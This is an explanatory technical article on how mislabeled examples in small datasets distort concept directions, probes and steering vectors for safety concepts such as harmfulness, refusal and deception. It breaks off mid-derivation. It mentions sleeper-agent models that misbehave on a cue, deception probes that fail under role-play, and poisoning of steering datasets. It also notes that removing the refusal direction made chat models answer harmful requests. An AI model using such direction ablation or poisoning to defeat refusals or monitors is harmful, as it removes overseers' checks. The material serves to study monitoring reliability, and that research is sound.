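# How labeling errors in very small example sets affect safety concepts inside AI models

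## How can a few labeled examples decide where a concept sits in a model?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, turn text into long lists of numbers and compute with them. Safety researchers want to know which patterns in these numbers correspond to a particular concept, such as a request being harmful or an answer being a lie. They can then watch for the pattern while the model runs, or try to strengthen or weaken it. The usual way to find a pattern is to collect example texts, label each as showing the concept or not, and compare the numbers the model produces for the two groups. Several well-known results come from a few hundred examples, and some from fewer than ten. People and machines both make labeling mistakes, and in a set this small a couple of mistakes are a noticeable share of the evidence.

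### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model computes one vector of numbers per token, and these vectors are called *activations*. In the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, one of the open models that Wu and Wei probed in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), each vector has 3,584 entries, so one can picture it as a point in a space of 3,584 dimensions.

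For many concepts, texts with more of the concept seem to lie further along a particular direction in this space. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a widely held hypothesis and lists truth, humor and sentiment among the concepts that researchers have studied this way.

Suppose a researcher wants to find a model's direction for "this request is harmful" and has 32 requests. Sixteen are harmful ("write a phishing email to a bank's customers") and sixteen are harmless ("write a thank-you email to a bank's customers"). The researcher runs each request through the model and saves the activations at one layer, at the last token, which gives 16 points with each label.

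### From labels to a direction

The simplest recipe is the *difference of means*. Write $\mathbf{h}_i$ for the activations of the harmful requests and $\mathbf{b}_i$ for those of the harmless ones. The concept direction is

$$\mathbf{d} = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\mathbf{h}_i - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\mathbf{b}_i .$$

The researcher scores a new request with activations $\mathbf{x}$ by taking the dot product $\mathbf{d}^\top\mathbf{x}$. A high score means the request lies toward the harmful side.

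Subtracting one group's average from the other's cancels what the groups share on average and leaves their differences, which may include some that nobody meant to capture. If the harmful requests happen to be longer, for example, the direction will also reflect length. Pairing the examples reduces this problem. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) gave the model each multiple-choice question twice, once ending in the answer letter that shows a behavior and once in the letter that shows its opposite, and averaged the differences. As *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the subtraction then removes everything the two members of a pair share. The answer letter still differs within each pair, and Panickssery and colleagues found that activations always separate by "A"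 and "B", so they checked that the activations also separated by behavior.

*Logistic regression* takes a different route. It looks for a flat boundary with the harmful points on one side and the harmless points on the other. With $y_i = +1$ for a harmful request and $y_i = -1$ for a harmless one, an algorithm adjusts a vector $\mathbf{w}$ and a number $c$ until they minimize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{32}\log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}_i+c)}\right)+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2 .$$

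The first term penalizes points that lie on the wrong side of the boundary or close to it, and the second keeps $\mathbf{w}$ short. The concept direction is $\mathbf{w}$, which is perpendicular to the boundary. Points far from the boundary on the correct side hardly affect $\mathbf{w}$, whereas a difference of means weights every example in a class equally.

Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that logistic regression may separate the classes better because it optimizes over all the points, not only the two averages. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) argues for the difference of means, because if the texts also vary in an unrelated feature, logistic regression can tilt away from the direction of truth while the difference of means still recovers it. In that paper's experiments,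 the two methods were about equally accurate as classifiers, but the difference of means had more causal influence on what the model wrote.

With 32 points in 3,584 dimensions, a boundary that separates the examples perfectly almost always exists for any labeling, even one chosen by coin flip. Perfect separation is therefore no sign that the direction means anything. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) faced this problem in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, with the original version of the method, built for image classifiers. They fitted a linear classifier to separate the network's activations on pictures of a concept, such as stripes, from its activations on random pictures, and named the vector perpendicular to the boundary a *concept activation vector*. They then measured the fraction of, say, zebra pictures for which a small step along that vector would raise the network's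 "zebra" score. Since a random set of pictures also yields a vector, they repeated the fit, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and kept a concept only if the fractions differed consistently from one half.

### Probes, steering vectors and how to score them

Both recipes produce a *probe*, a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a label from activations. A *steering vector* is a concept direction that a researcher adds to the activations while the model generates text, $\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\mathbf{d}$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and a negative $\alpha$ weakens the behavior. A probe shows only that the direction correlates with the concept, but if steering changes the output, that is evidence that the model uses the direction. When Arditi and colleagues added their direction to the activations for harmless requests, one model refused to list the health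 benefits of yoga. When they removed the component along the direction from all activations, 13 chat models answered harmful requests that they would normally refuse.

*Sparse autoencoders* find directions without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is called a *feature*. Labels still matter afterwards, when researchers have to decide which of the many thousands of features stands for harm. They often decide by checking which features are active on a small labeled set.

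The usual score for a probe is *AUROC*, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. For example, 16 new harmful requests and 16 new harmless ones form 256 pairs, and a probe that ranks 240 of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.94. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score of 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards. The score also depends on the test set's labels, so an error in them can make a probe look better or worse than it is.

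### Which layer, which token

In the running example, the layer and token were already given. In practice, researchers usually use labels to choose these too. Arditi and colleagues computed one candidate vector for every layer and for every token between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. They then used another 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests to pick the candidate that best controlled refusal while otherwise changing the model least.

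Labeled examples can lead researchers to choose a poor layer. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) rebuilt earlier lie and deception probes and usually chose each probe's layer by AUROC on held-out examples from its own training set. For one deception probe on Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, this method gave layer 4. They then used a new test in which true answers came from the ordinary assistant and false answers came from the same model playing characters such as a flat-earther. The probe's AUROC on this test was 0.65 at layer 4 and 0.86 at layer 22, which the team had chosen using a different set of labeled examples.

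The choice of token can even change which concept the researcher finds. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports two directions, both computed from harmful and harmless prompts by difference of means. The one taken at the last token of the instruction serves as a harmfulness direction, while the one taken at the last token before the model starts its answer serves as a refusal direction.

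### How small the sets are

Refusal has become a standard test case, and later work such as *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) applies Arditi and colleagues' method to its own example sets. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) found a concept's direction mostly without labels, by taking the axis along which differences between activations vary most. They still needed some labels to decide which end of the axis meant "true" and which layer to use. Researchers at Anthropic built a probe from just one question, "Are you a helpful AI?", with the answers yes and no.

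| Work | Concept | Examples behind the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | model about to misbehave | 1 pair |
| Zou and colleagues | truthfulness, honesty and others | typically 5 to 128, mostly unlabeled |
| Kim and colleagues | visual concepts such as "arms" | 30 pictures per concept in one experiment |
| *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* | harmfulness | 100 harmful, 100 harmless |
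| Arditi and colleagues | refusal | 128 harmful, 128 harmless |
| *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* | refusal | 450 harmful, 450 harmless |
| Panickssery and colleagues | seven behaviors, including refusal | 290 to 1,000 pairs (408 for refusal) |

Deception probes have the widest range of training set sizes. Von Klinski and colleagues compared deception probes trained on anything from a single pair to 129,776 responses. Researchers also use small labeled sets to choose among finished probes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) selects its best all-round deception probe with 25 honest and 25 deceptive samples from each of three datasets.

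Whether so few examples are enough depends heavily on the test. Anthropic tried its one-pair probe on "sleeper agents", models it had deliberately trained to misbehave when a certain cue appears. The probe picked out the prompts that set off the bad behavior with an AUROC above 0.99. Von Klinski and colleagues applied the same recipe to the role-play answers described above and got 0.55, barely better than guessing. When they placed the true and the false answers under the same role-play instruction, the AUROC fell to 0.33. Wu and Wei trained probes on between 32 and a million labels and also found that results depended on the dataset. On some public safety datasets, 32 labels brought a probe close to the ceiling. On their own set of true and false statements, paired so that only the answer differed, probes on every Qwen2.5 model stayed near chance when labels were few. Their explanation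 is that in many public datasets the wording alone is enough to predict the label.

### Reading a model and training it

The methods described so far don't change the model. They use the labels to pick a readout from it, so a wrong label can spoil only the readout. Starting over is also quick. Panickssery and colleagues needed about five minutes on one graphics processor for each steering vector.

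Labels can also go into training. In fine-tuning, an algorithm adjusts the model's own parameters until its outputs fit the labeled examples. A wrong label then becomes part of what the model learned, and it can alter how the model represents the concept in the first place. There is no separate vector to throw away. (Some training methods limit the reach of each label. Gradient routing, for example, restricts which parameters a labeled example may update.)

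Panickssery and colleagues used the same pairs for steering and for fine-tuning, with different results. GPT-4 rated the free-form answers of Llama 2 7B Chat on a ten-point scale. For corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, the unmodified model scored 2.82. Adding the steering vector raised this to 4.70, and fine-tuning on the corrigible answers raised it to 6.49. For sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, steering raised the score from 0.58 to 1.26, but fine-tuning on the sycophantic answers lowered it to 0.00. So a result about labels in steering, including wrong labels, does not necessarily hold for training.

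The two uses are sometimes combined. Zou and colleagues also fine-tuned small add-on matrices to move a model's activations toward a target computed from contrasting prompts, so an error in the direction would end up in the weights. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests that steering against a character trait could remedy unwanted changes from fine-tuning.

### Kinds of labeling error

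The *flip rate*, written ε, is the share of examples given the wrong label. In the set of 32 requests, one wrong label makes ε about 3% and two make it about 6%.

*Random mislabeling* strikes examples of a class regardless of their content. A tired annotator presses the wrong key, and a request for a bread recipe lands among the harmful ones. It could just as well have been any other harmless request. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, imitate this by swapping the positive and negative answers in some of their 800 training pairs. (What they term "random corruption" is something else: there they replace examples with strings of random characters.)

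*Systematic mislabeling* mainly affects examples that share some feature other than the concept being labeled. If a human or model annotator marks every request containing the word "kill" as harmful, then "how do I kill a frozen process on my laptop?" and similar questions all get the wrong label. These errors all shift the estimate of the concept in the same direction.

An *ambiguous example* may contain no mistake to correct. Competent annotators can disagree about how to label "which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed?", since a careful parent and a poisoner might both ask it. A correct label can also fit more than one concept. In the training data for lie detectors, honest answers are often also obedient. Von Klinski and colleagues separated honesty from obedience using arithmetic questions in which the right answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer followed it.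 All but one of the earlier probes ranked the wrong answers as more honest, with AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39 on Llama 3.3 70B.

In *data poisoning*, an attacker deliberately adds or alters examples to change the result, which doesn't require flipping any labels. Anderson and colleagues simulated one such attack on a dataset about cooperating with other AIs by replacing part of it with pairs about seeking power. They warn that people who build steering datasets have not always reviewed or protected them carefully. A small set may hold too little evidence to tell an attack from an accident. For example, two harmless "kill" questions among 16 harmful requests could come from an attacker, a bad keyword rule or two individual labeling mistakes.

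## How far does a wrong label move a concept direction?

When a concept direction is computed as a difference of means, randomly wrong labels shorten the vector but, on average, don't change its direction. In a small set, the vector also contains noise, because the quirks of a few examples never average out completely. Random label errors shrink the part of the vector that reflects the concept, so noise makes up more of what remains. Labeling errors that follow a consistent pattern turn the vector, however many examples there are.

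### Random errors shorten the vector

The researcher wants the direction $\Delta = \mu_+ - \mu_-$, where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the averages over an endless supply of harmful and harmless requests, respectively. The vector computed from actual examples, $\hat\Delta$, estimates $\Delta$.

Now let a share $\varepsilon_+$ of the requests labeled harmful be harmless, and a share $\varepsilon_-$ of those labeled harmless be harmful. If the mislabeling is random, the misplaced requests are typical members of their true class. On average, the two labeled groups then lie at

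$$(1-\varepsilon_+)\mu_+ + \varepsilon_+\mu_- \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-\varepsilon_-)\mu_- + \varepsilon_-\mu_+ ,$$

and subtracting the second from the first gives

$$(1-\varepsilon_+-\varepsilon_-)\,\Delta .$$

With two wrong labels among the 16 in each group, both error rates are 12.5%, and the expected vector points in the same direction as $\Delta$ but is three quarters as long. The expected vector is zero if half the labels in each group are wrong, and it points in the opposite direction if more than half are.

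Shortening the vector does little harm by itself. A probe's ranking of requests doesn't depend on the vector's length, so the AUROC stays the same. A shorter steering vector has a weaker effect, but the researcher can compensate with a larger $\alpha$. When Anderson and colleagues swapped the labels of some of their 800 pairs, the vector got shorter but barely changed direction.

The error rates here are the fraction of each labeled group that is mislabeled, as in *Learning from Label Proportions* (2020). Other work uses the chance that an annotator mislabels an example. The two definitions agree when the classes are equally large and annotators err equally often on both, but otherwise they can differ widely. For example, if an annotator mislabels one in ten of each class in a set of 10 harmful and 90 harmless requests, the group labeled harmful contains nine harmful requests and nine harmless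 ones. Its $\varepsilon_+$ is 50%, and the vector shrinks to about half its length.

*Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) proves that, given unlimited data, random label flips do not worsen the performance of a classifier based on the difference of means, if every label has the same chance of flipping and that chance is below one half. Logistic regression has no such general protection. The paper contrasts its result with an earlier one by Long and Servedio, who constructed data that a line separates perfectly but on which any amount of such noise makes logistic regression and similar methods no better than guessing. Their data is a worst case built for a proof. The difference between the two methods also shrinks as the penalty $\lambda$ on the length of $\mathbf{w}$ grows, because strongly penalized classifiers of this type approach the difference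 of means.

### Chance turns it

A real set has only $n$ examples per class, so their average differs by chance from the true class average. We assume for now that within each class, each of the $d$ coordinates varies independently around its mean with standard deviation $\sigma$. Averaging $n$ examples reduces the variance of each coordinate to $\sigma^2/n$. Subtracting one class's average from the other's adds their variances, giving $2\sigma^2/n$ per coordinate. Summed over all coordinates, the squared length of the error is about $2d\sigma^2/n$.

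In *Concept activation vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) derive a more general version that allows the two classes to have different covariance matrices, $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$. These matrices record how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The covariance of the difference of means is then $\Sigma_+/n_+ + \Sigma_-/n_-$.

Random mislabeling hardly changes this error. A harmless request in the harmful pile scatters around a different mean, but it scatters just as widely. (If the number of wrong labels is itself a matter of chance, that adds some variation, but only along $\Delta$.)

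In thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any fixed one. The estimate is therefore the long side of a right triangle. One leg is the true part, with length $(1-2\varepsilon)|\Delta|$ if both groups have the flip rate $\varepsilon$. The other leg is the random error, with length $\sqrt{2d\sigma^2/n}$. Dividing the true leg by the long side gives the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between the estimate and $\Delta$:

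$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{(1-2\varepsilon)|\Delta|}{\sqrt{(1-2\varepsilon)^2|\Delta|^2 + 2d\sigma^2/n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{R}{n(1-2\varepsilon)^2}}}, \qquad R = \frac{2d\sigma^2}{|\Delta|^2}.$$

$R$ measures how noisy the concept is. With correct labels and $R$ examples per class, the two legs are equally long and the estimate is 45° off.

The flip rate appears only in the product $n(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, which acts as an *effective sample size*. A set with $n$ examples per class and flip rate $\varepsilon$ locates the direction about as well as a clean set with $n(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ examples per class. A flip rate of 10% therefore reduces accuracy about as much as discarding 36% of the examples. A 20% flip rate is equivalent to discarding 64% of them, and a 30% flip rate to discarding 84%.

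El Firdoussi and Seddik (2024), in *High-dimensional Learning with Noisy Labels*, found the same structure for ridge regression, which fits the labels +1 and −1 by least squares with a penalty on the length of the vector. They studied the case where the numbers of examples and dimensions are both large and similar in size. Randomly flipping labels multiplies the signal in the classifier's scores by $1-2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate averaged over the classes, but leaves one of the noise terms unchanged. When examples far outnumber dimensions, that term vanishes and moderate flipping barely reduces accuracy.

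### Sixteen examples and a thousand

For a concept with $R = 32$, the formula gives these cosines between the estimated and the true direction:

| Wrong labels in each group | 16 per class | 100 per class | 1,000 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 20% | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| 30% | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.91 |

With 16 examples per class, mislabeling 20% of them lowers the cosine from 0.58 to 0.39, widening the angle from 55° to 67°. With 1,000 per class, the same error rate lowers the cosine only from 0.98 to 0.96, widening the angle from 10° to 17°. A hundred examples per class with 30% wrong labels give exactly the same cosine as 16 with none. Reaching a cosine of 0.9 takes about 136 correctly labeled examples per class, or 379 if 20% of the labels are wrong.

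Most of the error in the small set was there before any label went wrong. This makes the effect of a single label easy to misread. Suppose a harmless request takes the place of one of the 16 harmful ones. The estimated vector swings by about 12°, but its angle with $\Delta$ grows by less than 2° on average. Nearly all of the swing comes from exchanging one example's random scatter for another's, and a different, correctly labeled harmful request would have swung the vector about as far. So if a vector jumps after someone corrects a label, that mainly shows how small the set is. (In logistic regression, the effect of one label also depends on how close the example lies to the boundary.)

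A cosine of 0.39 is far above chance. In the 3,584 dimensions of the Qwen2.5 model mentioned earlier, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. If the scatter is equal in all directions, 0.39 is also enough for an excellent probe. $R = 32$ then puts the class means 15σ apart, and along a vector that is 67° off they are still almost 6σ apart, which gives an AUROC above 0.999. A probe can therefore have a near-perfect AUROC even when its direction is mostly noise.

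Random error affects steering more, because the researcher adds the whole vector to the activations, including its random component. With 16 examples per class and 20% wrong labels, the random component is more than twice as long as the component along the true concept direction. Wrong labels also shorten the true component, and raising the steering strength $\alpha$ to compensate lengthens both components.

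### Measurements of the noise

Results in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* suggest realistic values for $R$. For each of 36 datasets about a model's behavior and personality, the thesis compares steering vectors from random subsets with the vector from all 500 pairs, using layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat. For most datasets, the cosine was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. With a correction for the overlap between each subset and the full set, the formula gives an $R$ below about 31 for the first result and below about 24 for the second. An $R$ of 32 is therefore realistic, though on the noisy side. The content shared within each pair cancels, so unpaired sets may well be noisier.

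$R$ also differs from concept to concept. Setting $n = 1$ in the formula gives the typical cosine between a single pair's difference and the true direction, which is 0.17 for $R = 32$. The thesis reports nearly the same quantity, the cosine between each of 250 differences and their average. Behaviors with a higher cosine were steered more reliably, and their vectors settled with fewer pairs. If the formula holds, wrong labels turn the vectors most for the behaviors that are hardest to steer.

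Random error also makes a vector from a small set too long, so a long vector is not evidence of a strong concept. With $R = 32$ and correct labels, the estimate from 16 examples per class is about 1.7 times as long as $\Delta$, while the estimate from 1,000 has almost exactly the right length. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) likewise reports that the raw difference between positive and negative activations shrank as the number of examples grew, even though steering improved. Vectors from small sets worked best at low steering strengths, while those from larger sets could be used at higher strengths before the text became incoherent.

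Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, tested how quickly the random error falls as examples are added. They kept the concept examples fixed and redrew only the $N$ random examples they were compared with, for $N$ between 10 and 300. For each $N$, they computed 50 vectors and summed the variance of each coordinate across them. For the difference of means, this sum is in theory exactly the total variance of a single random example divided by $N$. They proved that logistic regression also approaches a $1/N$ decline under certain conditions.

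The experiments covered several image classifiers, a small network that predicts income, a sentiment classifier based on the language model BERT, the 1.7-billion-parameter chat model SmolLM2, and two models that combine images and text, CLIP and LLaVA-1.5. The variance fell roughly as 1/N in all of them. Wenkmann and Garreau fitted curves of the form $a/N + b$, where $b$ is a remainder that more random examples do not remove:

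| Method | ResNet-50 (images), layer 2 | BERT (text), layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 7.24/N + 0.011 | 2.42/N + 0.000 |
| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.100 | 4.02/N + 0.121 |
| Support vector machine | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 2.69/N + 0.215 |

On the ResNet-50 fits, going from 10 to 300 random pictures cuts the variance by 95% for the difference of means, 86% for logistic regression and 37% for the support vector machine, which is another way to fit a flat boundary and the default in the original concept activation vector software. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of means, with as many random examples as possible, for a stable direction.

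Their experiments did not include wrong labels, so they support the $n$ in the effective sample size but not the factor $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. However, a randomly drawn negative example may happen to show stripes, and it then acts like a wrong label. Because the concept examples were held fixed, their results also leave out the variance those examples contribute, which matters for safety sets where both groups are small. In separate runs, using more concept examples also made the vector more stable.

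Scores computed from the vector can stay unstable after the vector has settled. Wenkmann and Garreau also tracked Kim and colleagues' score, the fraction of zebra pictures that a small step along the vector pushes toward "zebra". In most settings, the score stopped getting steadier as $N$ grew. They attribute this to pictures for which the step has almost no effect, so a tiny turn of the vector changes the sign of that effect.

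### Errors that share a feature

Now take the annotator who marks every "kill" question as harmful. Let the harmless ones make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the group labeled harmful, and let $u$ be the offset of their average activations from the average $\mu_-$ of the requests labeled harmless. The group labeled harmful then averages $(1-\varepsilon)\mu_+ + \varepsilon(\mu_- + u)$, and subtracting $\mu_-$ leaves

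$$(1-\varepsilon)\Delta + \varepsilon u .$$

If the misplaced questions were typical harmless requests, $u$ would be zero and the vector would only shrink. Any part of $u$ that is parallel to $\Delta$ also affects only the length. The perpendicular part turns the vector. If $u$ is entirely perpendicular, the angle follows from

$$\tan\theta = \frac{\varepsilon\,|u|}{(1-\varepsilon)\,|\Delta|} .$$

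Suppose the word "kill" and the topics that come with it shift the activations three times as far as harmfulness does. The vector then turns by about 18° when 10% of the examples labeled harmful are actually harmless questions containing "kill", and by 45° when 25% are. This angle doesn't depend on the number of examples, so collecting more data with the same annotator doesn't reduce it.

The next table adds the random error back in to compare the two sources of error. It again uses $R = 32$ and assumes that an eighth of the requests labeled harmful (two in 16) are harmless and that all the harmless labels are correct. Each entry is the angle between the estimate and $\Delta$.

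| Requests labeled harmful | 16 per class | 100 per class | 1,000 per class | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 55° | 29° | 10° | 0° |
| An eighth wrong at random | 58° | 33° | 12° | 0° |
| An eighth are harmless "kill" questions | 59° | 38° | 25° | 23° |

With 16 examples per class, the angle is almost the same whether or not the two wrong labels have anything in common. Beyond about 230 examples per class, the systematic error contributes more to the angle than chance does.

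The size of the angle is a poor guide to the damage, however. If we ignore random error and measure scores from the average of the harmless requests, the vector with 10% "kill" questions gives the average harmful request a score of $(1-\varepsilon)|\Delta|^2 = 0.9\,|\Delta|^2$. It gives the average harmless "kill" question a score of $\varepsilon|u|^2$, which is also $0.9\,|\Delta|^2$. A turn of only 18° is enough to make the probe score a question about a frozen process as high as a request for a phishing email. The random turn in the earlier example was much larger, at 67°, but left the AUROC almost perfect. A test set without harmless "kill" questions would not reveal the problem.

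One bound holds whatever caused the error. A lemma in *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (2026) implies that

$$\sin(\theta/2) \le \frac{|\hat\Delta - \Delta|}{|\Delta|} ,$$

with no assumption about how the activations are distributed. If the error is a fifth as long as the true vector, the estimate can be at most 23° off. For very small sets the bound is of no use. With $R = 32$ and 16 clean examples per class, the error is longer than $\Delta$ itself, and the lemma rules out no angle at all.

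Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, study the general case, in which the chance of a wrong label may depend on both the example's features and its true class. Such dependence doesn't always change the vector's direction. If annotators mostly err on borderline requests, and these lie halfway between the two class means, then $u = \Delta/2$, so the vector keeps its direction and shrinks less than it would under random errors.

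### Where real activations differ

The least realistic assumption is probably that activations scatter equally in every direction. The result of Schnoor and colleagues lets us adapt the cosine formula to unequal scatter by replacing $2d\sigma^2$ with the total variance of the two classes, and $R$ keeps its meaning. But if a few directions carry most of the variance, the random error will mostly lie along them, so one small set may give a much better or worse vector than another. The reassuring AUROC calculation also fails, because if a vector leans toward a highly variable feature, such as the length of the request, its scores will vary with that feature.

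*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* shows signs of such uneven scatter. With equal scatter across the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2 7B Chat, even a very noisy concept with $R = 200$ would have class means more than 6σ apart, and the two groups would hardly overlap along the line between their means. But the groups overlapped considerably for the behaviors that were hardest to steer. Some of this overlap may come from content that the two members of a pair share, which cancels in the steering vector but not in the individual activations. The thesis also reports that other linear directions separated the same groups almost completely, but this is weaker evidence because there were only 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions.

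Anderson and colleagues point out that activations are not normally distributed. The difference-of-means calculation doesn't require normality, as long as the variances are finite. Only the conversion of distances into AUROC uses the normal distribution.

A more serious problem is that a concept may not have a single $\Delta$. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that in the datasets that were hardest to steer, many of the individual differences were scattered widely or even perpendicular to their average. Harmful requests might, for instance, form one cluster about malware and another about poisons, each with its own offset from the harmless requests. The average direction would then depend on the mix of the two, and 16 examples can easily contain too many of one kind. Labeling errors confined to one cluster would also change the mix, and with it the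 vector's direction.

The choice of negative examples, which represent "not the concept", has a similar effect. Schnoor and colleagues warn that concept activation vectors can depend strongly on these rather arbitrary examples. Two researchers who label every example correctly but use different harmless requests as negatives may estimate different vectors. In that case, a cosine with "the true direction" measures similarity to only one of those vectors.

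Finally, the number of examples in the formula is the number of independent examples. People often write small sets by hand or generate them from a template, and 16 requests that differ only in the name of a weapon may carry little more information than one. Their labels aren't independent either, since an annotator who misunderstands the template will get all 16 wrong.

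## What does research on noisy labels predict for very small sets?

Most research on noisy labels uses thousands or millions of examples. For sets of a few dozen, it predicts that a linear probe can fit every wrong label. If the errors are random, the probe may still rank new requests well, although its direction becomes less accurate. If the errors share a cause, the probe tends to learn them as part of the concept. The best-known mathematical correction requires knowing the error rates, which are very hard to estimate from so few labels.

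### Any labeling fits

A flat boundary can fit any labeling of a small enough set of points. This follows from a 1965 result by Thomas Cover, who counted the labelings that such a boundary can separate. In $d$ dimensions, a boundary exists for every possible labeling of up to $d+1$ points if the points are in general position, which for a set this small means that no point is a weighted sum of the others with weights that add up to one.

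To output exactly +1 or −1 for each example, a linear probe in $d$ dimensions must satisfy one equation per example, $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}_i + c = y_i$, using $d+1$ adjustable numbers. With 64 examples in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2 7B, there are 64 equations and 4,097 unknowns, so a solution exists even if every label is wrong. By Cover's formula, the share of possible labelings that a linear probe can separate doesn't fall to one half until there are 8,194 points, far more than 64.

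A researcher therefore can't find a mislabeled request by looking for one the probe fails to fit. Near-duplicates are a partial exception, because the probe needs unusually large weights to separate two requests that have almost the same activations but opposite labels.

Neural networks can fit arbitrary labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, after replacing every label with a random one. An Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures but only 9.78% on new ones, about what guessing gives. The same network scored 89.05% on new pictures when trained on the true labels with the usual regularization (measures that discourage overfitting). When only some labels were random, the networks still fitted all of them,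 and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

Zhang and colleagues also constructed a two-layer network with $2n+d$ parameters that can produce any labeling of $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions. For 64 examples in 4,096 dimensions, that is 4,224 parameters, while a language model has billions. Despite this capacity, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out, the same networks reach very good test accuracy on natural data even with all regularization switched off. How well a network performs on new data depends on which of the many perfect fits the training procedure finds.

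### The shared pattern comes first, if the set is large enough

Networks tend to learn what many examples have in common before they memorize exceptions. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a small network 100 times, each time from a different random starting point and for one pass through the data. On real images, the network got some examples right in almost every run and others wrong in almost every run. When they replaced the images with random noise, the examples differed in difficulty only about as much as they would by chance. They concluded that the easy images fit simple patterns, which the network learns within the first pass. The smallest training set they describe had 1,000 images.

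Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, observed the two phases when they trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. At first, the network predicted the true class even for many of the mislabeled pictures. Later it memorized the wrong labels.

They proved that a linear classifier can behave the same way. Logistic regression usually starts from $\mathbf{w}=0$, and each training step moves $\mathbf{w}$ in the direction

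$$\sum_i \frac{y_i\,\mathbf{x}_i}{1+e^{\,y_i\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}_i}} .$$

At the start, every example has a weight of one half. If the classes are equally large, the first step therefore points exactly along the difference of means, in which the correct majority outweighs random errors. As training continues, the weights of well-fitted examples shrink, so the mislabeled examples make up a growing share of each step until the classifier has fitted them too.

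The theorem applies only when there are slightly more examples than dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions and a 10% flip rate, it covers sets of roughly 4,100 to 4,550 examples.

For much smaller sets, we can extend the calculation from the previous section, with $n$ examples per class, flip rate $\varepsilon$ in both classes and equal scatter in all directions. Take a harmless request labeled harmful. The first step contains a $1/n$ share of that request's own activations, which shifts its score by about $d\sigma^2/n$ toward the wrong label. The pattern in the other examples shifts it by $(1-2\varepsilon)|\Delta|^2/2$ toward the right one. The first shift is larger whenever

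$$n < \frac{R}{1-2\varepsilon} .$$

When $R=32$ and an eighth of the labels are wrong, the limit is about 43 examples per class. With 100 per class, the first step puts most mislabeled requests on their true side, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment. With 16 per class, the probe memorizes the wrong labels from the first step, so a researcher who checks the training set for requests that the probe is slow to learn will find none.

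Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, derived a similar divide for a small neural network trained on the labels of a weaker one. When data is abundant, the network corrects wrong labels early in training, though training for too long can undo the benefit. The network overfits when data is scarce, and whether the overfitting does harm depends on how much data there is.

### When fitting wrong labels is harmless

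Chatterji and Long (2020) proved in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime* that a linear classifier can fit every wrong label and still be nearly as accurate as possible on new examples. They studied the *maximum margin classifier*, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training points. Logistic regression without a penalty approaches this classifier if it trains long enough on separable data.

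Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular to each other, so the classifier can fit a mislabeled request by using a direction specific to that request. New requests have hardly any component along that direction. The proof shows that the losses of any two training examples always stay within a constant factor of each other, so a few wrong labels can't dominate training.

Let the class means be $+\mu$ and $-\mu$, so that $\Delta = 2\mu$, and let $N$ be the total number of examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the classifier's error rate, measured against labels with a noise rate of $\eta$, is at most

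$$\eta + e^{-c|\mu|^4/d} .$$

The main conditions, for some sufficiently large constant $C$, are

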